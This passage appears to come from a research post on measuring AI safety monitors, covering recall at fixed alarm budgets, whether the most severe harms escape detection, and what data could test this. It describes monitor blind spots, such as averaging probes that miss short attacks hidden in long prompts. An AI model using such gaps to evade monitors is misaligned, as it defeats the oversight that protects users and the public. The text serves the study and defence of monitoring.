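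Recall at a fixed number of alarms, the main rival to R, is the natural measure for human review. Suppose reviewers can read 10,000 of 10 million agent runs, 100 of which are harmful. At its test-set false-alarm rate, the strict ICP would flag about 98,000 runs, including 80 harmful ones. Reviewers reading a random 10,000 of these would find about 8 harmful runs. If the traffic instead resembled the harmless coding sessions, ICP would flag about 9,000 runs, and reviewers could read them all and find all 80 harmful ones. That estimate uses a false-alarm rate of 0.09%, which comes from only three flagged sessions. The data are also compatible with a rate of 0.27%, at which reviewers would find about 30.

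In practice, reviewers would read the highest-scoring runs first, so they should find more than 8 even in the first case. Predicting how many requires ICP's recall when it flags 0.1% of traffic, but the published tables give recall only at thresholds aimed at 1% and 5%.

To measure recall at a fixed alarm budget, a team sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags the share of real traffic that the budget allows, which requires no labels. The team then runs the monitors on known harmful cases and counts how many each catches. Anthropic does something similar when it sets thresholds on WildChat and tests them on red-team attacks. Reporting recall at several budgets, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 alarms per 10 million outputs, would show whether the monitors' ranking depends on the budget.

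R adds nothing here, since it ranks monitors in the same order as recall when their budgets are equal. But a collection of known cases may leave out kinds of harm the team didn't think of, and recall measured on that collection won't reflect how well a monitor catches them.

### Could the worst harms be the hidden ones?

A budget can't help if the monitor lacks the information it needs. The theorem on unpredictable harm implies that every classifier has an extremal risk of 1 if the part of severity that can't be predicted from its inputs has a heavier tail than the part that can. Several findings suggest that AI monitors do miss relevant information.

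In cybersecurity, the same text can be harmful or harmless depending on who wrote it. Alfano and colleagues treat network scanning as harmful only when its purpose is malicious, but a monitor can't check whether a user owns the network. The four Google monitors in the earlier table flagged 5% to 14% of short, harmless prompts about cybersecurity, compared with 0.1% to 0.7% of everyday short prompts.

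*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports that every monitor it covers caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the model refused than of those it answered. Recall measured on all harmful requests would then overstate recall on the answered ones, which are the requests that lead to harm. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, based on its pre-release tests of models, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

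But a monitor can also miss harm that is detectable from its input. In Google's tests, a simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones, because a short harmful request barely changes the average of a very long prompt. The rolling-window probe, which looks for the most suspicious stretch of text, missed only 3% of the long attacks. The information needed to detect most of them was therefore available, so the theorem didn't apply. Severe harm may be easier to detect than mild harm, since a complete set of weapon instructions contains more telltale detail than a vague hint.

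The hidden-tail case is more plausible if severity means damage in the world than if it means how dangerous the text itself is. Under either definition, the theorem requires both that some information be missing and that the hidden part dominate the most severe cases. One sign of this would be recall that keeps falling as severity rises, with alarms matched to events at each level. None of the results above break recall down by severity.

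### Data for a test of the conditional risk

To test the conditional risk on a real monitor, and to see how many severe outputs it leaves out, a team would need:

- severity labels with at least two harmful grades, such as mild and severe
- the monitor's score for each output, or a record of both the lower and the top alarm
- a random sample of outputs with no alarm, with known sampling probabilities.

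Each of the following sources has some of this:

| Source | Severity | Alarms | Outputs with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exchanges of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Rubric scores, reduced to yes or no | Continuous scores | Included, but written by attackers |
| Agent runs of Alfano and colleagues | Yes or no | Continuous scores, two thresholds | Included, but 45% of runs are harmful |
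| Messages of Tuzhykov | Yes or no | Record, review or block | Included, but about half are harmful |
| Claude conversations graded by Sharma and colleagues | Four grades | None | Drawn from real traffic |
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | No severity grades | None | Public conversations |

Anthropic's red-team exchanges come closest to testing whether recall falls as severity rises. The rubric counts the required details in an answer, and the researchers call an answer harmful if it gets at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer. They could report recall separately for answers just above that cut-off and for the most complete ones. This still wouldn't show how the monitor performs on ordinary traffic.

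Companies with layered monitoring may already have better data. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with activation probes, then a model-based reviewer, then a human response, as well as audits of internal traffic. Such a system could record alarms at several levels for the same output, and the audits could supply the missing sample if they include unflagged traffic.

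An outside team could start with a million public conversations. Suppose it sets a monitor to raise at least a lower alarm on 10,000 of them and a top alarm on 1,000 of those, then grades all 10,000 and a random 20,000 of the rest. If 1 in 1,300 conversations were severe, as in the Claude data, about 770 would be. If the monitor raised at least a lower alarm on 80% of these, about 154 would have no alarm, and the random sample would contain about three, too few for a reliable estimate. Finding about 30 would mean grading 200,000 conversations with no alarm, which is feasible only if a language model does most of the grading. The grader should then be a different model from the monitor, or the two may miss the same harms.

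At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a million conversations would contain only about ten severe cases, so even grading every conversation would give only a very rough estimate of the conditional risk. Only a company with far more traffic could measure it well this way.
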